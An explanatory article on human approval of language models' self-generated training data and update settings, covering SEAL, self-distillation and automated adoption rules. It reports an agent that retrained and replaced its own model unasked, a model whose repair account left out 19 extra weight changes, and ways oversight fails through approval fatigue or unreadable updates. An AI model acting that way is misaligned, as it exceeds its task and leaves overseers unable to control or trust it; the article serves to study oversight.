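# Human review of model-generated training data before a self-update is applied

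## What it means to review a model's self-update

Human review of self-updates is a proposed safeguard for language models, the programs that generate text in ChatGPT and Claude. Some models now write the examples for their own next round of training, and some also choose the training settings. Under the safeguard, a person examines each such change and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect.

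Human review of a model's self-update partly resembles code review, in which a second programmer reads a change to software before it goes live. A programmer can usually work out what a changed line of code will do, but a training example affects a model through a calculation that can slightly shift billions of numbers, and nobody can follow that calculation by reading the example.

### Weights, and what training does to them

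Those numbers are the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes each weight as the strength of a connection between artificial neurons, which controls how much one neuron's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Everything the model can do afterwards, from using French grammar to declining a request for bomb-making instructions, depends on the same set of weights.

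A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, so it starts from one checkpoint and ends in another. A variant that uses fewer computing resources keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook and estimates that each needs about as much memory as a short phone video. The owner can attach or remove an adapter, which makes a bad change easy to undo, but adapters suit small changes better than large shifts in skill.

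Ordinary fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the model tries. A person or a program grades the answer, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* compares the process to a child learning to walk through repeated attempts. Developers often use human graders to train a model to behave acceptably, which includes refusing dangerous requests. Testers track refusals with the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model declines. When an update is made by reinforcement learning, a reviewer may have only tasks and a grading rule to read, with no written answers.

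New training changes the same weights that hold a model's old abilities, so it can damage those abilities. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Any change in behavior that an update was not meant to produce is a side effect, and side effects can appear far from the subject of the training. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote six sets of new material into a released model one after another, rehearsing the earlier sets along the way, and tracked its scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Three scores ended 3.0 to 4.7 points lower. The score on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, fell 13.7 points, including 8.2 after the first set alone.

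### Which models keep learning after release

Most publicly used language models do not learn after release. According to Transformer, developers of the most capable models fix the weights at deployment, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change the model. Claude can seem to remember past chats because it keeps notes on them in a separate database and consults them much as it would an attached file.

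The alternative to frozen weights is continual learning, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe as the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. In October 2026 a Mint columnist still treated frozen weights as the rule and continual learning as something the large laboratories had yet to ship. He guessed that safety worries were the main obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives catastrophic forgetting as the reason. That seems likelier, since a product that lost old skills whenever it learned new ones would be hard to sell even if it were safe.

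Specialized systems have moved further. The startup Trajectory retrains companies' models on users' corrections, retries and edits. As of June 2026 it did so weekly and aimed to do so hourly or at every interaction, according to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, from November, lists Harvey and Rogo, which build AI for lawyers and financial analysts, among the companies using the platform on open-source models. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, also updates its coding model frequently. Trajectory's training signal comes largely from people reacting to the model's output, so its updates are similar to self-updates but not the purest cases.

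The purest cases of self-update are still in the laboratory. In SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model writes notes and then trains on them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a scheduled offline phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first moves what it picked up during use into longer-lasting weights, then generates synthetic examples, filters them and fine-tunes on the rest. The tests used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and Google has announced no plan to put the method into a product. People set the training rules in advance, but an automatic calculation determines which examples the model trains on.

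### Why old tests stop describing the model

Developers test a model heavily before release, and the value of those tests depends on the model staying the same. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an architect of open AI systems at the company, describes what ordinary users expect: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He adds that a continually learning model could behave differently for different users.

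According to Liu and colleagues, a released model comes with a benchmark report, a review by testers who deliberately attack it, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact file. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a different file, so the owner has to redo them all. Liu and colleagues consider this loss of certification a more serious problem with learning after release than the computing time it takes.

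The remedy proposed by Liu and colleagues shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Many released models are compressed by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, so a range of slightly different numbers rounds to the same value. Liu and colleagues confine new learning to that range. Rounding the updated weights again reproduces the released file exactly, and the owner can remove the update by subtracting it. The method stored 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts. But the model that answers users runs on the unrounded weights and behaves differently from the one that passed the tests, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the old validation carries over. The owner can return to the tested version, but that does not show that the current version is safe.

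*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes how a previously safe model that keeps learning can become unsafe, either because malicious users plant harmful training data or because later learning accidentally erases its safety training. The Mint columnist adds that regulators often use a model's size or the computing power used to train it as a stand-in for its abilities. A small model that keeps learning could grow much more capable without ever crossing a threshold based on either measure.

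*Position* (2026), a paper on systems trained by reinforcement learning, makes the opposing argument that a fixed system, even one tested exhaustively, is not the safer choice, because the world around it changes and the system then either degrades or needs people to step in. This is partly right, since a support assistant that still quotes last year's refund policy does harm. But a company can often supply a new policy through a database that the model consults, without changing the weights. And even if the argument justifies updating the model, it gives no reason to skip the check on each update.

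Updates also build on each other. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learns twenty facts one at a time, and after each step the experimenters check whether it can still use the earlier ones. If $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights before step $i$, training on the next fact gives a change $\Delta_i$ and new weights

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \Delta_i.$$

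The change a self-update makes depends on the model's starting weights as well as on the fact being taught. The same examples can therefore have a different effect in June, after ninety other updates, than they had in March, so a test on the original model is weak evidence of the June result.

A reviewer can also miss small losses. Liu and colleagues measured what happens each time they re-round the weights to make room for more learning, which produces a new version of the file. The change in test scores from any single event was within the noise, so someone approving the versions one by one would have had no statistical reason to reject any of them. But when they pooled five events from three runs, they found an average loss of 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.24, and all five changes were negative.

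### One assistant, one update a day

Suppose a company runs its customer-support assistant on an open model whose weights it holds. Each day the assistant goes through its recent conversations and proposes one update to itself, made of 2,000 question-and-answer examples of about 150 words each. That is 300,000 words a day, roughly three long novels. Products of this kind already exist. Datawizz (2026), for example, sells a service that turns agents' edits to suggested replies, and tickets that customers reopen, into training data for support models.

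An update to this assistant goes through a cycle of six steps.

1. The assistant writes a self-edit, the text that specifies the update. It contains the 2,000 examples, the training settings, or both. The settings make up the update directive, which fixes such things as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and the number of passes through the examples.
2. A person reviews the proposal and accepts, rejects or amends it.
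3. The company trains a trial copy, a duplicate of the assistant that serves no customers, and tests it.
4. If the results are good enough, the company releases the update, and the new weights start answering customers.
5. Staff monitor behavior in use: complaints, reopened tickets, odd refusals, refunds that nobody should have granted.
6. If something has gone wrong, the company rolls the assistant back, replacing it with an earlier checkpoint.

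An approval step is the point at which a person must accept an update before the company applies or releases it. The list has one at step 2, when the person has only the proposal to review. A company could instead put it after step 3, when the person also has test results, or require approval at both points. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, Trajectory's customers control which data enters training, and the resulting updates go through the customers' own tests and approval procedures before reaching users.

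In some designs, the proposed update contains no training examples for a reviewer to read. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to math problems and a limited number of test runs. The model wrote code that changed the weights directly, and its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen. Software checked each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it, a decision that human review would leave to a person. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights and no reserved check, tested its edits 18 times and still submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. A reviewer who briefly tried a copy of the edited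 model would have stopped that edit, but would probably have learned nothing from reading the altered weights.

For the trial copy, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends two sets of test requests: one that stays the same from version to version, so that results are comparable, and a fresh one that reflects how requests have shifted. It also defines a simple measure of drift between one version and the next, which in practice comes to a fraction of the fixed set:

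$$D = \frac{\text{number of test requests with a changed outcome}}{\text{number of test requests}}$$

An outcome here is the type of response that a version chooses, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the customer to a person or authorizing an action. Say the support company keeps 1,000 test requests and 20 of them have different outcomes after an update. Then $D$ is 0.02, and someone should look at those 20, particularly if they are refunds that the assistant used to pass to a person and now grants itself. $D$ does not detect changes in content. If the assistant starts quoting a 60-day refund window when the correct figure is 30 days, the outcome is still an answer and $D$ stays the same, so the company needs separate checks for correctness. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training for institutions that want control over their own models, treats comparison with the starting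 checkpoint as essential because side effects may appear anywhere, which also means the tests have to be broad.

A training run that looks normal cannot replace these tests. Liu and colleagues taught models eight programming libraries one at a time. The gain was about 10.7 points on libraries the model had known little about, but 2.7 points on the one it already knew best, even though the training error fell normally there too.

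If staff discover on Friday that Tuesday's update was bad, rolling back to Monday's checkpoint also discards the updates from Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Removing only Tuesday's update would mean erasing specific knowledge from the weights without harming the rest, which Search Engine Journal describes as an open research problem. A mistake is therefore easiest to fix before training begins, which is the main practical argument for having a person review the proposal.

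The cycle also assumes that updates enter at step 1. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model that powered it, though nobody had told it to.

### Foresight and pace

Whether human review of a model's self-updates protects anyone depends on whether reviewers can tell from a proposed update what the model will do afterwards, and whether they can keep up with the updates.

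Suppose the support company's reviewer reads all 2,000 examples and finds every answer accurate and polite. The company still needs to know how the assistant will behave after training on them, including with requests that none of the examples mention. That behavior also depends on the learning rate and on every earlier update. Experiments can measure how much the text of the examples reveals about the resulting behavior.

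The pace of updates affects how much time reviewers have and how closely they look. A weekly schedule leaves days for each decision, while an hourly schedule, which Trajectory has set as a goal, leaves less than an hour, day and night. Even at a manageable pace, reviewers may develop approval fatigue, checking less carefully as requests pile up, and approve the two-hundredth update after a glance.

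Either condition can fail while the other holds. With enough staff, the company could read every example and still approve a harmful update, if the harm isn't visible in the text. Or the examples could reveal everything but arrive faster than people can read them. Automated tests on a trial copy help with both problems to some extent, because they don't depend on a reader's stamina and they measure behavior directly. But a drift score only identifies the requests that the model now handles differently, and some of those changes may be improvements. A person still has to decide which changes are improvements, once a day for the support assistant and far more often for a system that learns hourly.

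## How a model writes its own training data and update instructions

SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write notes and then train on them. It is a good first case because its proposals are usually plain text that a person can read. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to a student who prepares for an exam by rewriting the lectures as notes. SEAL also trains the model to write better notes, scoring each set by how well a copy of the model does on a test after training on it. Zweiger and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, and later researchers have changed almost every part of the method.

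### One round of SEAL

The support company from the previous section might have a new returns policy that the assistant should know without looking it up. The model reads the policy document, which is the context, $C$, and writes a self-edit, $SE$. For factual documents, the model is prompted to write implications, which are statements that follow directly or indirectly from the text. If the policy gives 30 days for anything bought after 1 March, the model might write that a customer who bought a jacket on 5 March cannot return it on 20 April. Each line of the self-edit becomes a separate training example.

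A program then copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on those lines, using a LoRA adapter. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, the copy's weights are

$$\theta' \leftarrow \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE),$$

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that trains on example text. The copy next answers a set of test questions $\tau$ about the policy without seeing the document. The reward depends on whether the score went up:

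$$r(SE, \tau, \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fine-tuning on } SE \text{ improves the score on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last step changes the original model, so that it becomes more likely to write self-edits like the ones that earned a 1. In simplified form, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto \sum_{(C,\,SE)\,\in\,W} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE \mid C),$$

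where $W$ is the set of self-edits that earned a 1, each paired with its document, and $p_\theta(SE \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes that self-edit after reading the document. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. Self-edits with a reward of zero are not in the sum, so the step amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones, which Zweiger and colleagues chose after two standard reinforcement learning algorithms proved unstable. They also grade every self-edit on the current weights, since notes that helped an earlier version of the model may do nothing for this one.

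SEAL therefore changes weights in two places. It trains a copy of the model on the returns policy and discards the copy after the test. The reinforcement step permanently changes the original model by training it on the winning self-edits. An approval step that covered only the notes on the policy would miss this second change, which teaches the assistant how to write all its future notes. In the factual experiments, each round of reinforcement used the best self-edit for each of 50 passages, so a reviewer would have 50 short lists to read. Even if every statement in them were accurate, the reviewer would still have to guess what habits the model was picking up.

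### What SEAL achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of reinforcement learning and then tested the model on 200 passages with 974 questions. The model learned the passages one at a time in one setting and all 200 in a single training run in the other. The figures are the percentages of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

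| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage had almost no effect, so the rise from 33.5 to 47.0 percent is a real gain. About half of it came from having notes at all. The lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, is 0.7 points in the single-passage test, about seven of 974 questions. The 4.4-point lead in the other setting is more convincing.

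Changing the prompt also did better than reinforcement. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4 percent, and when they asked for a "long list" of implications, it reached 49.3. Two rounds of reinforcement with the original prompt reached 47.0. Two rounds still improved the results with every prompt they tried, by 2.5 points (the "long list" prompt) to 11.4, and took the rewriting prompt to 55.6. But in the example they print, the notes grew much longer during training, so the model may partly have learned just to write more. An assistant trained this way could give its reviewer more to read each month.

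The second experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. The self-edit was an update directive in which a model with about 1 billion weights chose which altered copies of the example grids to train on, such as rotated or resized ones, and set the learning rate and number of passes. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its prompt. Its choices worked in 20 percent of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5 percent afterwards.

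Those percentages come from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so successes rose from 8 to 29. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a single configuration that people had worked out earlier solved all eight. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn to choose sensible settings where they exist, but it provides little evidence about harder puzzles.

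Zweiger and colleagues also updated the model on one passage after another, keeping each change, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on the old passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this decline. Liu and colleagues wrote six sets of material into a model in sequence and tested rehearsal, which mixes earlier material into each update. After five later updates, the model kept 19.3 percent of its recall of the first set without rehearsal, and 84.8 percent when half of each update's training material came from earlier sets. Rehearsal would also make review easier because someone has already read the repeated half, although old text can have a new effect on changed weights.

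### A reward that scores only the task

SEAL's reward depends only on the score on $\tau$. If two sets of notes on the returns policy each raise the copy's score from two correct answers out of five to four, both earn a reward of 1, even if the second set also lowers the copy's refusal rate or makes it approve refunds without proof of purchase. In the factual experiments, the program kept only the best of five self-edits for each passage, so the harmful set would be chosen over the other if its copy got one more question right. Reinforcement would then make the model more likely to write similar notes, even though no one intended harm.

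The reward doesn't depend on whether the notes are true, so a false statement that helps the copy on the test questions gets the same credit as a correct one. A person who reads the notes could catch false statements that the automatic score doesn't detect.

A developer could add a safety term, such as subtracting points when the refusal rate falls. This would require testing every copy of the model on a set of harmful requests, and one round in the factual experiments involved 750 copies (50 passages, five self-edits, three repeats). Fine-tuning and testing each copy already took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round took about six hours on two high-end processors. The extra computation seems manageable. But the model would then be training to pass that particular refusal test, so the reviewer would need a different set of requests to check refusals independently.

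### Giving the model more of the decisions

In SEAL, people wrote the prompt for factual passages and fixed the training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let the model do both. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a template containing an instruction for turning any passage into training text and training settings such as the learning rate. It then filled in the template for each passage. In one version the model had no record of earlier attempts, and in the other it could consult an archive that showed the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores.

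The templates the model wrote never matched the 50.3 percent that SEAL's rewriting template scored at the start on 200 test passages. Without the archive they never passed 28.7 percent, and with it they peaked at 45.1 percent before falling to 36.5. The rewriting template also fell, to 40.7 percent, as the model kept training on its own output. These scores aren't comparable with those reported for SEAL, because Cheong and colleagues used a different model and left the original passage out of the training data. The results may also reflect the model's size more than the idea of letting it write its own templates.

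The archive version's first test template scored 4.4 percent, though its instruction, to write hypothetical scenarios and alternative explanations based on the passage, looks harmless. Cheong and colleagues attribute the low score to the learning rate, which was 0.0015 with 15 passes through the data. The template that scored 45.1 percent used 0.001 and ten passes. Few reviewers would reject the first template and approve the second just by reading them. The instruction may also have contributed to the low score, since hypothetical scenarios might leave out the facts that the questions asked about, but a reviewer couldn't have determined that from the template either.

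Without the archive, the model drifted towards metaphors and paradoxes. One template was for contradictions of the form "X is both A and not A, yet it functions as B". A reviewer could read every line of the resulting data and still not know whether a strange statement was an error or an intended output of the method.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, have the model decide where in its own weights to learn. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Their system, SCoL, reads a passage and writes a list of up to ten layer numbers. A program attaches adapters to those layers and trains them, in the factual experiments on notes that a separate SEAL-trained model had written beforehand. The reward at step $t$ is

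$$r_t = u - \lambda f,$$

where $u$ measures how well the updated model has learned the new passage, $f$ measures how much it has lost on earlier passages, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss counts. This addresses SEAL's forgetting directly, and Wang and colleagues report better learning and better retention than with ordinary fine-tuning in sequence. The reward still has no term for safety.

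A self-edit in SCoL is a list of layer numbers, such as "4, 9, 17". A reviewer can read the list quickly but can't tell from it how the model will behave after the update. The notes used for training are also readable, but the list determines which weights they change. During training, the program tried ten lists per passage and kept the best. During evaluation, the model wrote one list per passage, the program applied it without trying any others, and the updated model chose the layers for the next passage.

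### Who writes the questions, the answers and the score

Researchers have many other ways to train a model on its own output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as learning "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision", in a loop that runs automatically once started. Under that definition, an assistant that needs a person to approve every update is not fully self-improving. Developers who want the speed of automation therefore have a reason to leave out the approval step.

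The methods differ in how much of the material comes from people, and that largely determines what a reviewer could look at.

| Method | Questions | Answers | Score | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, factual passages | People | The model, as notes | Test questions by people | Plain statements |
| Keeping correct solutions | People | The model | Match with a reference answer, or a majority vote | Worked solutions that passed the check |
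| Self-play | The model | The model | Running code, or a majority vote | Tasks, attempts and scores |
| Self-distillation | People | The model | Probabilities from a copy that has seen a reference solution | Transcripts and unreadable numbers |
| Data-free self-training | The model, from a list of topics | The model | Probabilities from a copy that has seen the model's own solution | Model-written problems and unreadable numbers |

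The simplest method is to keep correct solutions. The model attempts problems that people wrote, a program keeps the attempts whose final answer matches the known one, and the model fine-tunes on those. SEAL's reinforcement step applies the same procedure to notes. This is the easiest case to check because a reviewer would see ordinary worked solutions. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out passes the filter, and the model trains on both errors unless a reviewer follows the steps and catches them.

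Some versions do without reference answers. The model solves each problem several times, and the program keeps the solutions that reach the most common answer. If the model makes the same mistake consistently, the program keeps the mistaken solutions. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in models that criticize their own work in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback. Self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and internal feedback can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL could write its own test questions for documents that come without any. The test would then have the same gaps as the training data, because the same model would write both.

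In self-play, the model both writes the tasks and solves them. It may start from only a short topic description. A program checks the solutions by running them as code, if the tasks allow it, or by majority vote, and the result becomes a score for reinforcement learning. For the support assistant, the model might invent a customer who wants to return a used kettle, draft eight replies and receive a score for each. The reviewer could read all eight and see that the fifth scored highest, but would have to guess which of its features the training will reinforce, such as the accurate statement of the policy or the apology at the start.

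Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a written judgment the training signal keeps. At one end, the model trains on the question, the full critique and the revised answer together. At the other, the judgment is reduced to a single number. Developers often prefer the number because it is easy to compute and optimize. The full critique would be much better for a reviewer because it puts the reason for the change into words.

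A model can also influence its training data without writing any of it, by choosing among existing texts. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. A program trained on a Llama model's ratings scored pages by educational value and discarded those with low scores. People wrote most of the remaining text, so a sample would look normal, and a reviewer of the finished collection wouldn't see which pages the model's ratings had helped remove. Other systems learn from the results of their own actions, including the user corrections that drive Trajectory's updates.

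### Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both start as the same model, so no stronger model is needed. The teacher gets extra information, typically a reference solution, while the student gets only the question.

The student writes an answer to question $x$, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position $t$ it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and that set of probabilities is $p_t$. The teacher reads the question, the extra information $z$ and what the student has written so far, and assigns its own probabilities $q_t$ for the same position. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, give the training loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink. Leaving out the handling of blank padding, it is

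$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and answers. Training changes only the student's weights in response to this loss.

Suppose the assistant, as student, has written "You can return it within" and must next give a number of days. Its weights still reflect the old policy, so it gives "60" a probability of 0.7, "30" a probability of 0.2 and everything else 0.1. The teacher, which has the new policy in its context, gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the student's distribution and $q$ is the teacher's. It is about 1.6 here and would be zero if the two distributions matched. Training reduces it by moving the student's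 probability from "60" to "30".

A reviewer who opened the transcript would probably find the assistant telling a customer that the limit is 60 days, which is the wrong answer that the update trains the model not to give. In SEAL, the model learns to imitate the text the reviewer reads, but here the text only marks where the teacher's corrections apply, and the corrections are in the probabilities. For 2,000 answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the student and the teacher would each produce 40 billion probabilities.

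The reference solutions are readable and are the natural thing to show a reviewer. Software could also list the positions where student and teacher disagree most, and a person could probably understand a few hundred of them. But the list would omit the many small shifts elsewhere, which also change the weights.

### Training from a list of topics

Ordinary self-distillation still depends on problems and solutions from people. In October 2026, Sick and colleagues, mostly at Google, published a method that needs neither. People supply only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a problem, a line of reasoning and an answer, and the teacher receives the reasoning and answer as extra information.

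Two automatic filters take the place of a human editor. The first has the model solve its own problem again from scratch, then solve a paraphrase of it, and discards the problem unless all three answers agree. The second has the student try the problem several times and discards it if the student always gives the expected answer, since there would be little left to learn. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the first filter measures consistency rather than correctness, so an error the model makes every time gets through.

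The method raised the smaller Gemma 4 model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, from 37.5 to 47.7 percent when the model answered without a reasoning phase. Averaged over three tests, the method recovered 88 percent of the gain from self-distillation on problems and solutions written by people. When the model could reason before answering, it started from a much higher MMLU score and gained only 1.2 points, though its score on grade-school math problems rose by 8.2 points.

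Sick and colleagues turned off both filters and replaced three quarters of the model's proposed answers with incorrect ones. With self-distillation, the model still improved on MMLU, to 40.8 percent, compared with 42.7 percent when they replaced none. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrupted data lowered the score to 33.1 percent, below where it started. A reviewer who found that most of the answers were wrong would naturally reject the update, which would be right for ordinary fine-tuning but would block an improvement with self-distillation. Reviewers therefore need to know the training method to judge whether the data is likely to help or harm the model.

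Sick and colleagues attribute the result to what the teacher model has already learned. The teacher uses the proposed answer as a hint, and a wrong hint shifts its probabilities only as far as the error is plausible to the model. This protects least against plausible mistakes, which a human reader is also most likely to miss.

A reviewer could have learned little about side effects from the topic list. When Sick and colleagues trained the smaller model on topics for MMLU and grade-school math, its score on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, rose 7.6 points. After they added topics for the commonsense test HellaSwag, the score fell to 4.9 points below its starting level. They tested knowledge and reasoning but did not measure refusals.

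These problems are hard to review because of when they are written, not how many there are. In the setup that gave the best MMLU score, the model wrote 285 problems in each of seven rounds, 1,995 in all, which is almost exactly what the support assistant proposes in a day. The teacher improves during training and writes each round's problems itself, so the second round's problems don't exist until the first round has finished. A reviewer who wanted to read everything before the model trained on it would have to stop the run seven times. Someone who approved the run once, at the start, could read only the topic list, the prompts and the filter rules.

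## What a human approval step contains

Approval covers only what the reviewer could see, so designing an approval step starts with choosing what to show the reviewer. The designer must also settle who the reviewer is, what the reviewer can decide, and how anyone could later prove that the company trained on the data the reviewer approved.

### What the reviewer receives

For the support assistant, the package would contain at least the 2,000 examples and the update directive. The reviewer could judge them better knowing where each example came from, what the update is for, how it differs from the last one and, if a trial copy exists, how that copy did on tests.

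*ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes a system that updates a model on a fast-moving subject, such as new versions of the Python programming language. A language model lists topics, searches the web and writes question-and-answer pairs, and a commercial service fine-tunes the model on them. The first round on Python had ten topics with ten pairs each. The system stores the web addresses behind every pair and the time it retrieved them. With the same information, the support company's reviewer could open the policy page behind an answer about refunds and notice that the assistant had read it before the policy changed.

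A cited page may not support the answer. ALAS requests citations and can block sites with a poor reputation, but Atreja lists fact-checking the data before training as future work. When a model generates its own tasks, there is no source page to check, and the reviewer should know this.

A stated purpose helps a reviewer spot material that doesn't belong. If the assistant says an update is for the new returns policy but forty of the examples concern password resets, the reviewer should ask why. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes a system that revises its own written instructions and tools after conversations. The model has to attach a structured rationale to each change, including diagnostics and the effect on scores.

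The model writes the rationale, so the rationale may be accurate but incomplete. Fan and colleagues took a copy of their 27-billion-weight model and overwrote part of one matrix (a table of weights) with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it found the damaged matrix, named it in its final explanation and capped the extreme values there. It also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. With the whole repair, the copy solved 33.0 percent of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the named matrix, the copy reached 55.0 percent. A reviewer who compared the diagnosis with the list of altered matrices would have had reason to ask for a test without the changes to the other 19.

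Code reviewers mostly read the lines that changed since the last version. Fan and colleagues claim that their edits to a model can likewise be "read, compared and taken back like a commit" (a commit is one saved change to a program). These edits are easy to undo, but reading them doesn't help a reviewer much. The best one added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and a reviewer couldn't tell from that why the model's math would improve or what else would change.

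Marking the examples that contradict an earlier batch would help a reviewer. For instance, a new example might give a 30-day limit where last month's examples gave 60 days. A list of new lines isn't much use, because nearly every line in a daily batch is new.

If the approval comes after a trial copy has been tested, the package can include the test results. Fan and colleagues had the original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random choices, then counted separately the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In one test, an edit fixed 14 answers and broke 4. A reviewer who saw only the net gain of ten would miss the four broken answers, which for the support company might be about refunds.

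### Approve, edit, return or reject

A reviewer who can only accept or reject has no good way to handle a batch that is nearly right. In *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that had ten hours to fine-tune a small model for a given test could also send data back for more work. After collecting or writing data, the agent checked that the format matched the test and removed garbled text, duplicates, unrealistic synthetic examples and leaked test questions. It then approved the data for training or returned it to the construction or selection stage. The agent was training another model, so this was not strictly a self-update, but the procedure would suit one.

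The two kinds of return would be useful to a human reviewer too. If the support assistant's examples teach the right refund limit but half of the answers break off in the middle, the plan is sound and the assistant should rebuild the examples. If the examples all come from one customer's complaints, the assistant should look for different material.

In AutoTrainess, the agent that builds the data also judges it. When Yu and colleagues removed the data tools, the overall score on one small model fell from 32.6 to 29.1, and the share of training commands that failed rose from 7.2 to 12.7 percent. Removing any of the other sets of tools lowered the score more, by 8.5 to 12.4 points. The agent lost its tools for finding and building data along with the three verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verdicts contributed on their own. The rise in failed commands suggests that much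 of the benefit came from catching formatting errors, which a program can do without a person.

If a reviewer edits a proposal, say by deleting 50 examples, any test results in the package still describe the old batch. Automatic edits cause the same problem. ALAS uses pattern matching and a small classifier to scan answers for unsafe content and personal details, and rewrites or removes whatever it flags. In a system like that, a person should review the data after the filters have run.

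Rejecting an update leaves the old model in place. ALAS makes this decision by formula. It trains a candidate and adopts it only if

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} \ge \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{old},g} - A_{\text{new},g} \le \rho \ \text{ for every guarded topic } g,$$

where $A$ is accuracy on questions kept out of the training data, $\gamma$ is normally one percentage point, and $\rho$ is the largest loss the operator will tolerate on a topic it has chosen to guard. Suppose the support assistant's overall accuracy rises from 80 to 83 percent while its accuracy on refund questions falls from 95 to 88. The company keeps the old model, provided that it listed refunds as a guarded topic and set $\rho$ below seven points. Atreja's example of a guarded topic is the fundamentals of the subject. The formula would protect refusals of harmful requests only if someone thought to list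 them.

In ALAS, a language model grades the test answers, and people's only job is to check a 5 percent sample of its grading to calibrate the thresholds. On the 50-question Python test, that would be two or three answers. Nobody has to read the training data or accept the new model.

Atreja reports that accuracy on the Python questions rose from about 15 to 90 percent in two rounds, but this figure deserves caution. The algorithm at the end of the paper tests the model on the data it has just trained on and has no adoption rule, which contradicts the main text. The introduction also still has "XX%" in place of a result.

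### Who decides

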